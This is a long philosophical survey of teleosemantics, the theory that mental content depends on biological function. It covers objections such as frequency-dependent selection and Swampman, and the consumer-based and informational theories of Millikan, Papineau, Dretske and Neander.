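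Natural selection is also too slow to explain most of what people think about. Joan can recognise her cat, but nobody's ancestors survived because they could recognise that cat. Teleosemanticists therefore count learning as a further source of functions. Dretske, for example, argued that a state can gain a function through conditioning, when the animal's brain starts using it to control a movement because doing so has led to reward.

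Garson goes further and counts selection among neural connections as a source of functions. As a brain develops, it keeps some connections because of what they do and loses others. The connections do not reproduce, so this is not natural selection in the usual sense, but Garson argues that being kept because of an effect is enough for a function. Bourrat (2021) objects that this seems to give functions to things that have none. For example, hard pebbles stay on a beach longer than soft ones because they resist the waves, but resisting waves is not the function of their hardness. Garson tries to exclude such cases by requiring a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting.

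### Finches and frequency

All these versions assume that a thing's function helps explain why it exists. Christie, Brusse and colleagues argue in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* that this holds only in unusually simple conditions. Zebras might have acquired stripes because flies avoided stripes, as long as the flies' preferences stayed the same. But if the flies evolve to prefer whatever pattern is most common, stripes help zebras only while stripes are rare, and may do harm as often as good. Under the selected-effect theory, the stripes' function is still only to reduce bites.

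Their real example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed birds fight for nest holes and drive off the black-headed birds, which spend less effort on fighting and more on raising their young. The standard model of such contests is the Hawk–Dove game. Suppose a nest site adds 2 units of reproductive success and losing a fight subtracts 8. Two red-heads fight with an even chance of winning, so each averages −3. Two black-heads share the 2 units.

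| Bird | Payoff against a red-head | Payoff against a black-head |
|---|---|---|
| Red-head | −3 | 2 |
| Black-head | 0 | 1 |

If one bird in ten is red-headed, red-heads average 1.5 and black-heads 0.9, so red-heads become more common. If half are red-headed, red-heads average −0.5 and black-heads 0.5, so red-heads become rarer. The averages are equal when a quarter of the birds are red-headed. In general, they are equal when the proportion of red-heads is *V/C*, where *V* is the value of the site and *C* is the harm from losing a fight, provided that *C* is greater than *V*. In the wild there are about three black-headed finches for every red-headed one.

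On the selected-effect theory, the function of red-heads' aggression is to win nest sites. Christie and colleagues agree that the theory assigns this function, but say it doesn't explain why a quarter of the birds are aggressive or why both types survive. They also doubt that it explains why red-heads exist at all, since models suggest that a population of only red-heads would collapse. If a few black-heads invaded a red-headed population, red-heads would decline until the two types reached the balance. Aggression would then never have given red-heads an advantage over their rivals, so the theory would seem to assign it no function.

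They think the objection is especially serious for theories of representation, because the success of sending a signal depends on how common it is for others to respond to it, and vice versa. The exceptions are mostly cases where one side does not adapt, as when an orchid tricks male wasps by imitating a female. Such deceptions are an awkward model for communication in general.

Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, replies that a function is only part of an evolutionary explanation. Even in simple cases, a full explanation must also mention the genes and the available alternatives. To show that functions are natural, we need to be able to work out a trait's function from its complete history, but not the history from the function. Okasha adds that, in the case of the invasion, winning nests still keeps aggression in the population once it reaches the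 balance. If aggressive birds stopped winning nests, selection would soon eliminate them.

Okasha sees harder problems when every bird is instead aggressive a quarter of the time, or when the population never reaches a stable balance. In the first case, it is unclear whether the function belongs to the aggressive act or to the strategy of being aggressive that often, because acts have obvious effects and probabilities do not.

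### What a theory of content needs from history

Shea (2024), in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, accepts that functions leave out much of the evolutionary story, but thinks a theory of content should leave it out. Such a theory must identify when a behaviour succeeded in the past and which conditions explain its success. These conditions matter most for descriptive content. Winning a nest is the function of a red-head's aggression, but a representation that guides the aggression is correct only if the conditions for success hold.

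Shea imagines a red-headed finch with one internal state that occurs when another finch is present and a second that occurs when there is a nest site. When both occur, they produce a third, which makes the bird attack. In the past, attacking contributed to survival and reproduction only when the nest site was good and the other bird would give it up. So the first state represents *a passive finch is present*, the second represents *there is a good nest site*, and the third is an instruction to attack. This holds even though attacks on other red-heads reduced the birds' success.

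If Shea is right, whenever a red-head mistakenly attacks another red-head, the attacking bird's first state misrepresents its opponent. This is reasonable if the bird fights because it has misjudged its rival. It would be less plausible if the state only detected finches and the bird attacked despite the risk that its opponent was a red-head. But Shea describes the example as idealised and says that other uses of the states would also help determine their contents.

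Shea treats seeds in a similar way. Some plants that live where droughts are unpredictable produce seeds that germinate in different years, so that one drought cannot kill them all. Christie and colleagues say that good years alone cannot explain this strategy. Shea agrees, but distinguishes the seeds from the parent. A seed that germinates in its first spring has the function of germinating then, and its condition for success is rain that year. The parent's trait has the function of producing a mixture of seeds, and its condition for success is that some years are good and others are not. Which part of the history matters for each content depends on the corresponding function.

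Dewey, in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.’s Objection*, asks why we should single out selected effects when other factors are also necessary to explain how common a trait is. Shea has a good answer for content: we use content to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, so past successes are especially relevant. But this does not show that selected effects are the only real functions in biology, and Shea does not claim that they are. He also admits that the concept of content applies less well when a population is neither near equilibrium nor moving in a regular cycle.

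### Can a population's history explain one animal's state?

Selection changes how common a trait is in a population, but beliefs and mistakes belong to individuals. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, argues that most teleosemanticists cannot explain the second by appealing to the first. If a drug makes someone misperceive a plant on her balcony, something about her present state must distinguish this perception from her earlier, accurate ones, because her species' history is the same in both cases. Natural selection also shaped human hands and plants' chemical signals, so a history of selection does not by itself distinguish things that represent from things that don't.

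Rama is right about hands, so a theory of content needs a further condition to separate representations from other things with functions. Teleosemanticists usually look for it in how organisms produce and use signals. But the drug example conflates two questions. The drug explains why the perception occurred, while history is supposed to explain why it counts as a mistake. Similarly, a blocked artery may explain why a heart stopped, but we need to know what hearts are for to say that the heart failed.

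A related objection, in *Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023), starts from the view that natural selection is a statistical summary of individual lives and deaths, not a cause. If so, selection cannot give a trait its function. This seems less damaging to Millikan's definition, which requires only that Joan's heart exist because earlier hearts pumped. Those hearts belonged to individuals, and their pumping had effects even if selection is not a cause.

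### Swampman

If functions depend on history, two physically identical things can have different functions. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by chance, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, and appears to continue his work.

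Swampman resembles Davidson only by accident, and has no ancestors and no past learning. According to the selected-effect theory, his heart therefore does not have the function of pumping blood. Millikan, discussing a similar accidental double, accepts that even scratching an itch would have no function for it. If content depends on such functions, Swampman also has no beliefs or desires. Causal-historical theories have a similar consequence for his words, because when he first makes the sound "Feynman", no chain of use connects it to anyone. Davidson concluded that Swampman would not mean anything by his words, because Swampman had never learned them by dealing with the things they are about.

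Many philosophers find this hard to believe. If Swampman goes to the fridge, it seems natural to say he wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. That description explains and predicts his behavior as well as it would Davidson's. Theories that count learning as a source of functions can soften the conclusion, since Swampman will soon begin to learn and some of his states may then acquire functions. But these theories still imply that he has no thoughts when he leaves the swamp.

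### Is the intuition simply wrong?

Millikan answers that Swampman's heart is like fool's gold, or like the XYZ on Twin Earth. People can mistake these for gold and water because the features they use to recognise gold and water are not what make something gold or water. Similarly, she thinks complex organisation is an excellent sign of functions in the actual world, but not what functions consist in. In the same way, turning litmus paper red is a sign of acidity but not what acidity is. Neander defended a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleological theories are generally about the nature of mental states, and being able to recognise beliefs does not make us experts on their nature.

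The analogy shows only that the intuition could be wrong. XYZ differs from water in its underlying structure, whereas Swampman has the same structure as Davidson. Someone who thinks that what makes a state a belief is the brain's present organisation could use the same analogy to argue that Swampman has beliefs. Millikan therefore needs an independent reason to think that a state's history makes it a belief in the way that being H2O makes something water.

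Millikan's reason is that only history explains how things can be defective. Swampman is subject to no norms, she argues, because nothing has determined what his parts are supposed to do. But if he takes a fox for a cat on his first evening, he seems to make the same mistake as Joan. Millikan can deny this, but then she is relying on her theory to reject an apparent counterexample to it. Her case depends on whether any rival theory can explain error without history.

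### Does an imaginary case matter?

Papineau thinks that Swampman is irrelevant because he takes teleosemantics to be a claim about what content is in the actual world, where no creature has appeared by chance with a working brain. A chemist who says that water is H2O is not analysing everything we might imagine calling "water", and a teleosemanticist need not analyse everything we might imagine calling a "belief".

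This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the theory as a definition of the word "belief", but it is less clear that the reply works if the theory is a claim about what beliefs are. If having a content just is having a certain history, then Swampman could no more have contents than XYZ could be water, and Papineau would have to join Millikan in rejecting the intuition. He could instead say that history fixes content in our world but that something else might fix it elsewhere. That would let Swampman have beliefs, but we would want to know what his beliefs and ours have in common.

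Swampman also raises a doubt about whether content explains what actual people do. He and Davidson behave in the same way, so Davidson's history seems to make no difference to what he does, given the present state of his brain. Several critics conclude that contents based on history cannot cause or explain behaviour. Dretske replied that history explains why the brain's connections are as they are, and so why a given state produces one movement rather than another. This gives content a role in explaining Davidson's behaviour, but implies that the same explanation would be false of Swampman.

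### Can functions do without history?

Other philosophers agree that content depends on functions but deny that functions depend on history. Hundertmark's *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (2023) examines two detailed proposals of this kind. Timothy Schroeder holds that a thing gets its function from a system that regulates it, as the body regulates its own temperature. A mental state represents prey, for example, if its function is to correspond to the presence of prey. To give the state that function, the system that produces it must tend to correct it when it does not match. Swampman's brain could make such corrections as soon as he existed.

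Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping because pumping would help. Nanay applies this account to the states that guide actions, such as the one that represents a cup's position when someone reaches for it. He also objects that historical theories rely on types of trait, such as hearts, and he thinks nobody can say what belongs to a type without already relying on functions.

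Hundertmark argues that the dispositions both theories require lead to a dilemma. If the dispositions depend on an organism's actual body and surroundings, content is too easy to lose. A blindfolded person's visual system cannot correct its states to match what is in front of her, but she can still have visual images and hallucinations. An injured animal, or one in an enclosure where nothing it does could affect its reproduction, would have none of Nanay's action-guiding representations. Since Nanay uses these to distinguish actions from mere movements, the animal would be unable to act.

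The alternative is to consider what the system would do in standard conditions. A sugar cube in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve if nothing covered it. But the standard conditions for a visual system include healthy eyes, properly connected nerves and enough light. Hundertmark thinks the natural way to specify these conditions is to say that everything works as designed, and design in organisms depends on past selection. If so, the theory is historical after all, and Swampman's states again have no content.

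The first half of the dilemma is convincing. The second half is weaker, because a defender might describe the standard conditions without mentioning design. But the most obvious ways to do this already failed for Amos. Defining them as average conditions would make them change if most mice were in outer space, and defining them as the best conditions would leave out the cats.

Gualtiero Piccinini offers the solution Hundertmark considers most promising, which is that functions depend on what traits of a type do or can do, not on what each individual trait can do. A damaged visual system can then have a function because other visual systems work. But this brings back Nanay's question about what makes something a member of the type. If the answer is common descent, Swampman's organs do not belong to the type. If it is present resemblance, we have to say how much a damaged organ must resemble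 the healthy ones. Hundertmark also doubts that the proposal avoids cases like Swampman or explains how content can affect behaviour.

### Would Swampman feel pain?

It is easier to believe that Swampman has no thoughts about Feynman than that he feels nothing when he stubs his toe. His brain is doing exactly what Davidson's would do, and many people think this is enough for pain. A teleosemanticist can agree by treating consciousness and content as separate, so that Swampman is in pain but his pain does not yet represent an injury.

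If consciousness depends on content, and content depends on history, then a creature with no history has no experiences. Dretske accepted this conclusion. In the 1990s he argued that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, and that what it represents depends on the function of the system that produces it. If the conclusion seems absurd, that is a reason to reject either the historical theory of content or the claim that consciousness depends on content.

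Papineau rejects the opposite view, that some experiences represent things because of their conscious character, which would give Swampman contents immediately. He can therefore allow Swampman to be conscious without giving him content. But then, if a cat walked past, Swampman could have an experience that felt just like Davidson's experience of seeing a cat, and Swampman's experience would be neither accurate nor inaccurate.

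## Content fixed by the user of a signal

Hearts and hands have functions because of selection, but they do not represent anything. Millikan and Papineau think a signal has content because some system uses it. Roughly, the signal represents whatever has to be true for that system to succeed in the way its ancestors did.

### Producers, consumers and Normal conditions

When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. In Millikan's theory, biosemantics, the beaver that slaps is the producer of the signal and the beavers that dive are its consumers. Selection or learning must have shaped the producer and the consumer to cooperate. A wolf that finds beavers by listening for splashes is not a consumer in this sense, because beavers did not evolve to splash for the benefit of wolves. Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, as they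 are inside a vervet's brain.

To find the content of a splash, we start with the consumers' function, which is to escape danger. We then ask how ancestral beavers managed to do this by diving. Diving helped them only when there was danger nearby, and otherwise it wasted energy. Danger is therefore a Normal condition for the consumers to do their job, and a splash represents danger at the place and time of the splash. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives a definition along these lines:

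*R represents S if R passes between a producer and a consumer with the right functions, and the least detailed Normal explanation of how the consumer performed its function has to mention S.*

Artiga specifies the least detailed explanation because a complete one would also mention such things as gravity.

A condition for success can be treated as content because it helps explain why the signal's consumer succeeds. As Pain and Mann (2024) point out in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, the consumer cannot observe the danger itself and can only respond to the signal. If beavers that dive when they hear a splash do better than beavers that ignore splashes, this must be because splashes have corresponded to danger often enough. This explanation relies on a relation between the signal and the world, which Pain and Mann take to be the basic form of representation.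 Unlike Dretske's information, this relation does not require a splash to guarantee danger.

### A honeybee's dance

A splash can vary only in when and where it occurs. Honeybees have a richer system. A forager that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in a figure of eight, waggling along the straight part in the middle. The direction of this waggle run, measured from straight up, matches the direction of the nectar, measured from the sun. The length of the run matches the distance. Millikan calls such a pairing a mapping rule. With an invented figure for distance, the rule might be:

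*A waggle run of t seconds, at an angle a to the right of straight up, represents nectar 1,000 × t metres from the hive, at an angle a to the right of the sun.*

Suppose the sun is due south, and a bee waggles for 0.8 seconds at 45 degrees to the right of straight up. Her dance represents nectar 800 metres to the south-west. A 0.4-second waggle at the same angle would have represented nectar 400 metres away in the same direction, and a 0.8-second waggle straight up would have represented nectar 800 metres to the south.

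We could invent any number of other rules that pair dances with places, but this one is correct because of what the consumers, the other bees, do. After this dance they fly 800 metres south-west, and in the past such flights have fed the hive when there was nectar there.

Suppose a farmer mows the field while the bee is dancing. The other bees fly 800 metres to the south-west and find no flowers. No bee has malfunctioned, and the dance is exactly like one that would have led them to food. But the rule depends on how dances and flights helped bees in the past, so the dance still represents nectar in that field, and it is false because there is none.

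The rule also gives content to dances that no bee has performed before. A new dance has no history of its own to fix its content, but it gets its function from the system that produces it. Papineau compares the dance to a chameleon's skin. Selection favoured a mechanism that matches the skin to whatever is behind it, so when the chameleon sits on an unusual branch, the resulting shade of brown has the function of matching that branch, even if no chameleon has ever been that shade before.

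Millikan thinks the dance has a second content, an instruction to fly to the nectar. She calls signals that both describe and instruct pushmi-pullyu representations, after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Artiga objects that her definitions would make every representation carry an instruction, because every representation has a consumer whose function is to do something in response. This would be unwelcome for beliefs, since Joan's belief that there is a cat in the garden does not by itself instruct her to do anything. Pain and Mann say that in complex systems a signal can describe the world without prompting any single action.

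### Papineau on desires and beliefs

Papineau states the idea in general form. Suppose a consumer responds to a representation *R* with behaviour *B*, and the consumer's purpose is to achieve an end *E*. Then *R* represents *C*, the condition that ensures that *B* brings about *E*. For the bees, *R* is the dance, *B* is flying 800 metres to the south-west, *E* is collecting nectar, and *C* is that there is nectar there.

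The end can be more specific than survival or reproduction. All of an animal's organs contribute to those, but each has a more specific function, such as pumping blood. Papineau applies this to desires. The specific function of Joan's desire for water is to get water into her body, and the desire has fulfilled that function once she drinks, even if her stomach is not working and the water does her no good.

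For animals with beliefs and desires, Papineau explains the content of desires first. A desire is for whatever effect led selection to favour the ability to form that desire. The selection may be natural selection, or learning in which the effect was a reward. A belief's content is then the condition under which actions based on the belief are guaranteed to satisfy the desires behind them. If Joan wants food and acts on a belief by going to the fridge, the belief represents that there is food in the fridge, because that would make her trip succeed.

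The account of desires seems to face counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who wants to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, something that can hardly have been rewarding in the past. People also want sunny weather, although wanting it cannot bring it about. Papineau could reply that people build such desires from concepts that already have content because of their role in simpler desires and beliefs. This reply is natural, but it would need a detailed explanation of how the concepts acquire their separate contents.

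The account of belief has a different difficulty, because actions rest on many beliefs. Joan's trip to the fridge also depends on her belief that the fridge is in the kitchen. If she is wrong about that, she may go hungry even though there is food in the fridge, so the truth of one belief does not guarantee success. Papineau therefore applies his account to whole sets of beliefs, and finds the content of each belief by comparing the sets that include it. Suppose Joan moves house and comes to believe that the fridge is in the hall. Her old trips succeeded if the fridge was in the kitchen and had food in it, and her new ones succeed if the fridge is in the hall and has food in it. Both conditions require that there is food in the fridge, which is the content of the belief she has kept.

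But even if all of Joan's beliefs are true, the floor might collapse on her way to the kitchen. Her success depends on countless conditions she has no beliefs about, and it would be strange to include them all in the content of a belief about food. A teleosemanticist might treat them as background Normal conditions, but must then say which Normal conditions are part of the content, a problem Millikan also faces.

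### Success without history

Papineau's account of belief develops an idea that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1927, now known as success semantics. According to success semantics, which does not involve selection, a belief is true in exactly the circumstances where the actions it leads to would satisfy the believer's desires.

Both theories explain why it is useful to attribute beliefs to people. If a man puts his lobster traps in a bay because he believes it has lobsters, the truth of his belief helps explain why he catches some. A success semanticist can say that this pattern exists today and that its evolutionary origin is irrelevant to whether the belief is about lobsters.

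Papineau replies, much as he does about Swampman, that all actual representational systems are products of selection, and that anyone who wants to understand how they work has to consider what their parts are for. He compares them to watches. We could count anything that reliably shows the time as a watch, even if nobody designed it, but there would be no point. This is a good reason for scientists to study the history of representational systems. But as Papineau says himself, the reason is practical, and it does not establish that history gives a state its content.

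A better argument for history concerns desires. Success semantics explains the content of beliefs by whether desires are satisfied, so it needs a separate account of what desires are for. Some of its supporters treat what a desire is for as an everyday notion that needs no further analysis. But a naturalist who wants to explain original intentionality can't leave it unanalyzed, because a desire for lobsters is already about lobsters. Selection is one way to provide the analysis, although there may be others, such as an account of how desires help keep the body in balance.

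### Signals that are usually false

Critics such as Alvin Plantinga and Tyler Burge object that evolution selects for practical success, not truth. One version of this objection starts from signals that are usually false. Papineau imagines vervet monkeys that give the eagle call at the slightest hint of an eagle, so that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the calls. Calling this readily could plausibly benefit the monkeys.

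In a hypothetical example, one in twenty of the dark shapes that cross the sky is an eagle. A monkey that looks up loses 1 unit of fitness, because it has to stop feeding. A monkey that doesn't look up when there is an eagle loses 100 units on average, because the eagle may kill it.

| Response to a dark shape | Cost if it is an eagle | Cost if it is not | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call and look up | 1 | 1 | 1 |
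| Ignore it | 100 | 0 | 5 |

The monkeys do better if they call and look up every time, even though 95% of their calls are then false. In general, responding is worthwhile if the probability of an eagle is greater than what a monkey loses by looking up divided by what it loses by missing an eagle. Here that ratio is one in a hundred.

The call still represents eagles, because false alarms leave the monkeys worse off and so do not explain why selection favoured it. Polo Camacho and Symons, in *Millikan’s biological explanation of mental representation*, quote Millikan as saying that content "is not defined by reference to any current causal or statistical tendencies".

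Millikan and Papineau take the call to mean that there is an eagle, because they want to explain the particular occasions on which looking up saved a monkey, and on those occasions there was one. A one-in-twenty chance of an eagle is enough to explain why the habit of looking up helps monkeys on average, so someone who wanted to explain only the average benefit could say the call means that there *may* be an eagle, which would make nearly all the calls true.

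Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, describes a real case. Cockroaches have fine hairs at the rear of the abdomen that respond to fast air movements. When the movement is strong enough, certain neurons fire and the cockroach runs away. Artiga thinks there is usually no predator, so the neural signal is probably false most of the time, but selection favoured the mechanism because there was sometimes a predator.

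### Lucky successes and useful falsehoods

A false belief can also lead to success by luck. In Papineau's example, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream because it believes the stream has water. The stream has dried up, but halfway there the monkey finds a pool and drinks. This satisfies its desire, so one might think that its false belief has served its function.

Papineau replies that the function of this belief was to help the monkey reach water in the stream, and it did not do that. In the same way, an insect's camouflage might save its life by delighting a child, whose laughter scares off a bird, but the function of camouflage is to hide the insect. Millikan's theory gives the same result, because it refers only to success that comes about in the Normal way. If the bees that fly to the mown field happen to pass other flowers, the dance is still false.

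Beliefs that are useful because they are false pose a harder problem. Papineau cites research on depression, which suggests that most healthy people overestimate their social standing while depressed people judge theirs accurately. Suppose that the flattering beliefs evolved because they keep people confident and enterprising. They would then serve a biological function precisely when people's standing was lower than they thought, which seems to be the wrong content for a belief that one's standing is high.

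Papineau says that such a belief has two functions, just as large earlobes may help with both hearing and controlling body temperature. The belief raises a person's confidence, and it also guides her actions when she tries to get what she wants. Only the second function determines its content. If she enters a popularity contest to win $100 because she thinks she is popular, she will probably not get the money unless she is right.

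This seems correct for a belief that guides decisions the way her other beliefs do. But it means we cannot work out a state's content just by finding an effect that selection favoured. We first have to know which of the state's functions is relevant to content. If a state did nothing except raise people's confidence, Papineau's account would give us no reason to call it a belief about social standing.

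### Could an experience always be wrong?

The false signals and beliefs discussed so far all belong to systems in which truth has sometimes been useful. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) considers representations that are false every time and in the same way. She calls this reliable misrepresentation.

Some philosophers believe that nothing is really coloured. If they are right, the experience of red that Joan has whenever she sees a ripe tomato is false, but it could still be useful. If her car always looks red to her, she can find it in a car park by looking for something red, whether or not it really is red. Mendelovici thinks that a theory of content should allow for experiences that are false but useful in this way, even if colours turn out to be real.

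Teleosemantics seems to rule out the view that nothing is coloured and that our colour experiences are therefore all false. If there have never been any colours, something else must explain why colour experiences helped our ancestors, probably the way different surfaces reflect light. The theory then implies that colour experiences represent these reflectances and are mostly true.

Artiga replies that the theory allows many kinds of persistent error. A toad raised in a laboratory that snaps only at food pellets may misrepresent them as flies all its life, and if flies became extinct, every toad would be in this position. Mendelovici says such errors would not last. If toads fed on pellets for enough generations, the pellets would explain why the toads' response survived, and the toads' state would come to represent pellets.

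Artiga accepts that teleosemantics excludes a permanent error of this kind, in which a state represents one property but a different property explains its selection. He does not see this as an objection, because it only restates the theory. In *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (2016), Mendelovici answers that a bad consequence counts against a theory however directly it follows. Her example is a theory on which whatever she imagines is true. It would follow immediately that she can predict the future, but that would not make the theory any more believable.

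She gives two reasons to think this consequence is bad. First, permanent errors might help explain how people reason. Someone who finds a rock heavy may infer that it would be just as hard to lift on the Moon, perhaps because they perceive heaviness as a property of the rock alone, when it also depends on the planet. Second, teleosemantics seems to make it too easy to prove that colours exist. We have useful experiences of colour, and the theory implies that we could not have them unless colours had existed.

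Artiga thinks scientists often reason this way. Some researchers have suggested that humans evolved a fear of spiders, and others have objected that very few kinds of spider are poisonous. Both sides assume that such a fear could have evolved only if there were enough dangerous spiders in the past.

To prove from teleosemantics that colours exist, Joan first has to know that her experience represents a colour and not a reflectance, and according to the theory that depends on what helped her ancestors. The proof is therefore harder than Mendelovici suggests. The more serious problem for the theory is that Joan cannot tell what her experience represents just by having it, which philosophers who trust introspection will find hard to accept. The rock example is less of a problem, because a teleosemanticist can say that Joan correctly perceives how hard the rock is to lift on Earth and then forms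 a false belief about the Moon.

### Uninfected food with no crow nearby

A consumer's success depends on many conditions, and Millikan's theory may include too many of them in a signal's content. Neander makes this objection with a frog that snaps at passing insects. Catching an insect did not help the frog's ancestors if the insect carried a disease, or if a nearby crow was about to eat them. So the theory seems to imply that the frog's visual state represents *food that is not infected, with no crow nearby*, and so on indefinitely.

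One response is to count only conditions that are specific to the signal. There is oxygen in the air whether or not the frog has seen an insect, so oxygen is not part of the content. There is usually no crow nearby in either case, so this response may also exclude the absence of crows. But it does not exclude the condition that the food is uninfected, because there is no uninfected food when there is no food.

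Millikan appeals instead to the producer. She rejects many readers' interpretation that, on her theory, the consumer alone determines content. She argues that the frog's visual system could have the function of signalling uninfected food only if it responded to something that carried information about infection, such as a particular pattern of light, but no pattern of light carries this information.

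This argument about infection is hard to accept without also applying it to food, because the frog's eyes detect neither disease nor nutritional value. Small moving things have usually been nutritious, but presumably they have also usually been free of disease. If that kind of regularity is enough for the frog's state to represent food, it should also be enough for the state to represent freedom from disease. If it is not enough, the state does not represent food at all.

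Artiga's restriction to the least detailed explanation may work better. We have to mention food to explain why snapping ever helped frogs, but infections and crows only to explain why it sometimes did not. It is still difficult to say when an explanation is detailed enough without relying on what we already think the frog represents.

### The kimu

In 1992 Paul Pietroski made up a story about simple creatures called kimu. Their only predators, the snorf, hunt them at dawn in the valley where they live. The kimu are colour-blind, but a mutation gives one of them an internal state that red things cause and a tendency to approach such things. Every morning this kimu climbs a hill to see the red sunrise, and so escapes the snorf. Its descendants inherit the mutation, which spreads only because it keeps them away from snorf.

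According to Millikan's theory, the internal state represents that a place is free of snorf, because approaching red things has helped the kimu only when it took them to snorf-free places. Pietroski thinks it is obvious that the state represents red. The kimu alive today may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one if they did. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk towards it.

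Millikan accepts that the state represents fewer snorf in that direction. She argues that we must distinguish what a state represents from what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could not represent food, since nutritiousness is not visible. Carolyn Price defends the same conclusion by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But people climb hills to see the sunrise, so a desire to see red may be a good enough reason.

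Papineau replies, more convincingly, that the story is ambiguous. If the state only sends the kimu up hills, it seems reasonable to say that it represents safety. Pietroski's readers may be imagining creatures with ordinary vision, which could also use the state to find apples or avoid blood. Several kinds of behaviour would then depend on the state, and the condition they all relied on might well be that something is red. The consumer can also be another part of the visual system. For example, a state represents the edge of an object if later stages of vision use it to work out where whole objects are.

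This reply implies that a state's content can change while its causes stay the same. If the kimu started with the simple mechanism and later evolved to use it for finding apples as well, the state would stop representing safety and start representing red, even though red things had caused it all along.

Neander and Peter Schulte think that theories like Millikan's also conflict with the science of vision. Vision scientists generally hold that animals represent the surface features of things, such as colour and shape, before they represent whether those things are useful or dangerous. A scientist with this view would say that a kimu approaching the flag had seen red correctly and responded in a way that was now dangerous, whereas Millikan would say that it had misrepresented the place as safe.

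## Content fixed by the causes of a signal, and the frog's many candidate contents

People who say that the kimu's state represents red focus on what causes the state rather than on what the kimu gain by acting on it. Dretske and Neander built theories around this idea. Like earlier causal theorists, they hold that a perceptual state represents something that causes it or reliably occurs with it, but they use past selection to determine which of these things it represents.

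### Dretske's bacteria

In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, or carrying information about. Information in his sense cannot be false, but a state can fail to carry the information it is supposed to carry, and he hoped this would explain misrepresentation.

He tested the idea on certain ocean bacteria that cannot live in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer them down towards sediment where there is little oxygen. If a bar magnet leads them upwards, they die. They seem to have made a mistake about where the oxygen-free water is.

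Dretske doubted that this was a clear case of error. Magnetosomes helped earlier bacteria by pointing towards the sediment, but they did so by aligning with the surrounding magnetic field, so one could say their function is to indicate the direction of that field. Near the bar magnet they indicate it correctly, and the bacteria die because following the field no longer takes them to safety. The history of selection also supports saying that their function is to indicate the direction of the sediment, but only that description implies that the bacteria made a mistake.

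Ordinary perception raises the same difficulty, called the distality problem, which Fodor's theory also faced. When Joan sees a chair across the room, her visual state represents a solid object some distance away. If it represented the light reaching her eyes, it would be odd for her to walk over and sit down. But her visual system can detect the chair only by detecting the light, so whenever detecting solid objects helped her ancestors, detecting patterns of light helped them too.

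Giving the bacteria a second way to find the sediment, such as a sensor for dim light, would not help. Their inner state might then have the function of indicating *a magnetic field in this direction or dimmer light in that one*.

Dretske concluded that an animal can represent a distant thing only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect that thing. A dog may know its owner by sight and then learn to recognise her footsteps, her voice and the sound of her car. As with Fodor's cows, no fixed list of sights and sounds covers everything that might come to cause the dog's internal state, but the owner is involved in every case.

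The argument does not quite establish that the dog's state is about its owner. On any given day the dog has learned only so many cues, and its state could represent those cues today and a longer list tomorrow. Garson and Peter Schulte have disagreed about whether this kind of learning solves the problem. The learning requirement also seems too strong, because animals have innate perceptual abilities and can presumably see distant things without learning new ways to detect them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske appears to have dropped the requirement by 1988, except for the kind of content that explains behaviour. He then had no explanation of how innate perceptual states represent distant things.

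Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, raises a further problem about learning. Like Cummins, he thinks it unrealistic to require a perfect correlation while an animal learns. But if a weaker correlation is enough, a bird's state may correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks. Each of these correlates with the reward to some extent, so learning does not single out one of them as the content.

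### Neander's two conditions

Neander's informational teleosemantics uses responses in place of Dretske's strict notion of information. A system responds to something if that thing causes it to do something. For example, red surfaces cause Joan's visual system to enter a certain state. If selection favoured her ancestors' visual systems partly because red surfaces had this effect on them, then her visual system has the function of responding to red in this way, and the state represents red.

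But red surfaces affect the eye only by way of light, so selection must also have favoured responding to the light. Neander therefore adds a second condition. Leaving aside a further requirement about similarities between representations, her definition is roughly:

*A state R of a sensory system represents C, and not some nearer cause P, if:*

1. *selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and*
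2. *if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.*

Suppose a dark speck passes a frog. The speck changes the pattern of light on the frog's retina, and activity in the retina and optic nerve then produces R in the brain. The frog responds to the speck by responding to the retinal pattern, but not the other way around. The second condition therefore excludes the retinal pattern and, for the same reason, the light and the activity in the optic nerve.

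The first condition excludes the content that the speck is nutritious. Whether it is nutritious makes no difference to the frog's eyes, so selection cannot have favoured the visual system for responding to nutritiousness. R therefore represents something small, dark and moving. The condition also excludes the contents that the speck is free of disease and that no crow is nearby, which are hard to exclude on Millikan's theory.

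The theory unexpectedly implies that Dretske's bacteria, if they represent anything at all, do not represent the lack of oxygen in the sediment, because it does not make their magnetosomes turn. The Earth's magnetism does make them turn, by producing the field around them, and the second condition favours this more distant cause over the local field. The bar magnet would then lead the bacteria to misrepresent the Earth's magnetism, but not the oxygen.

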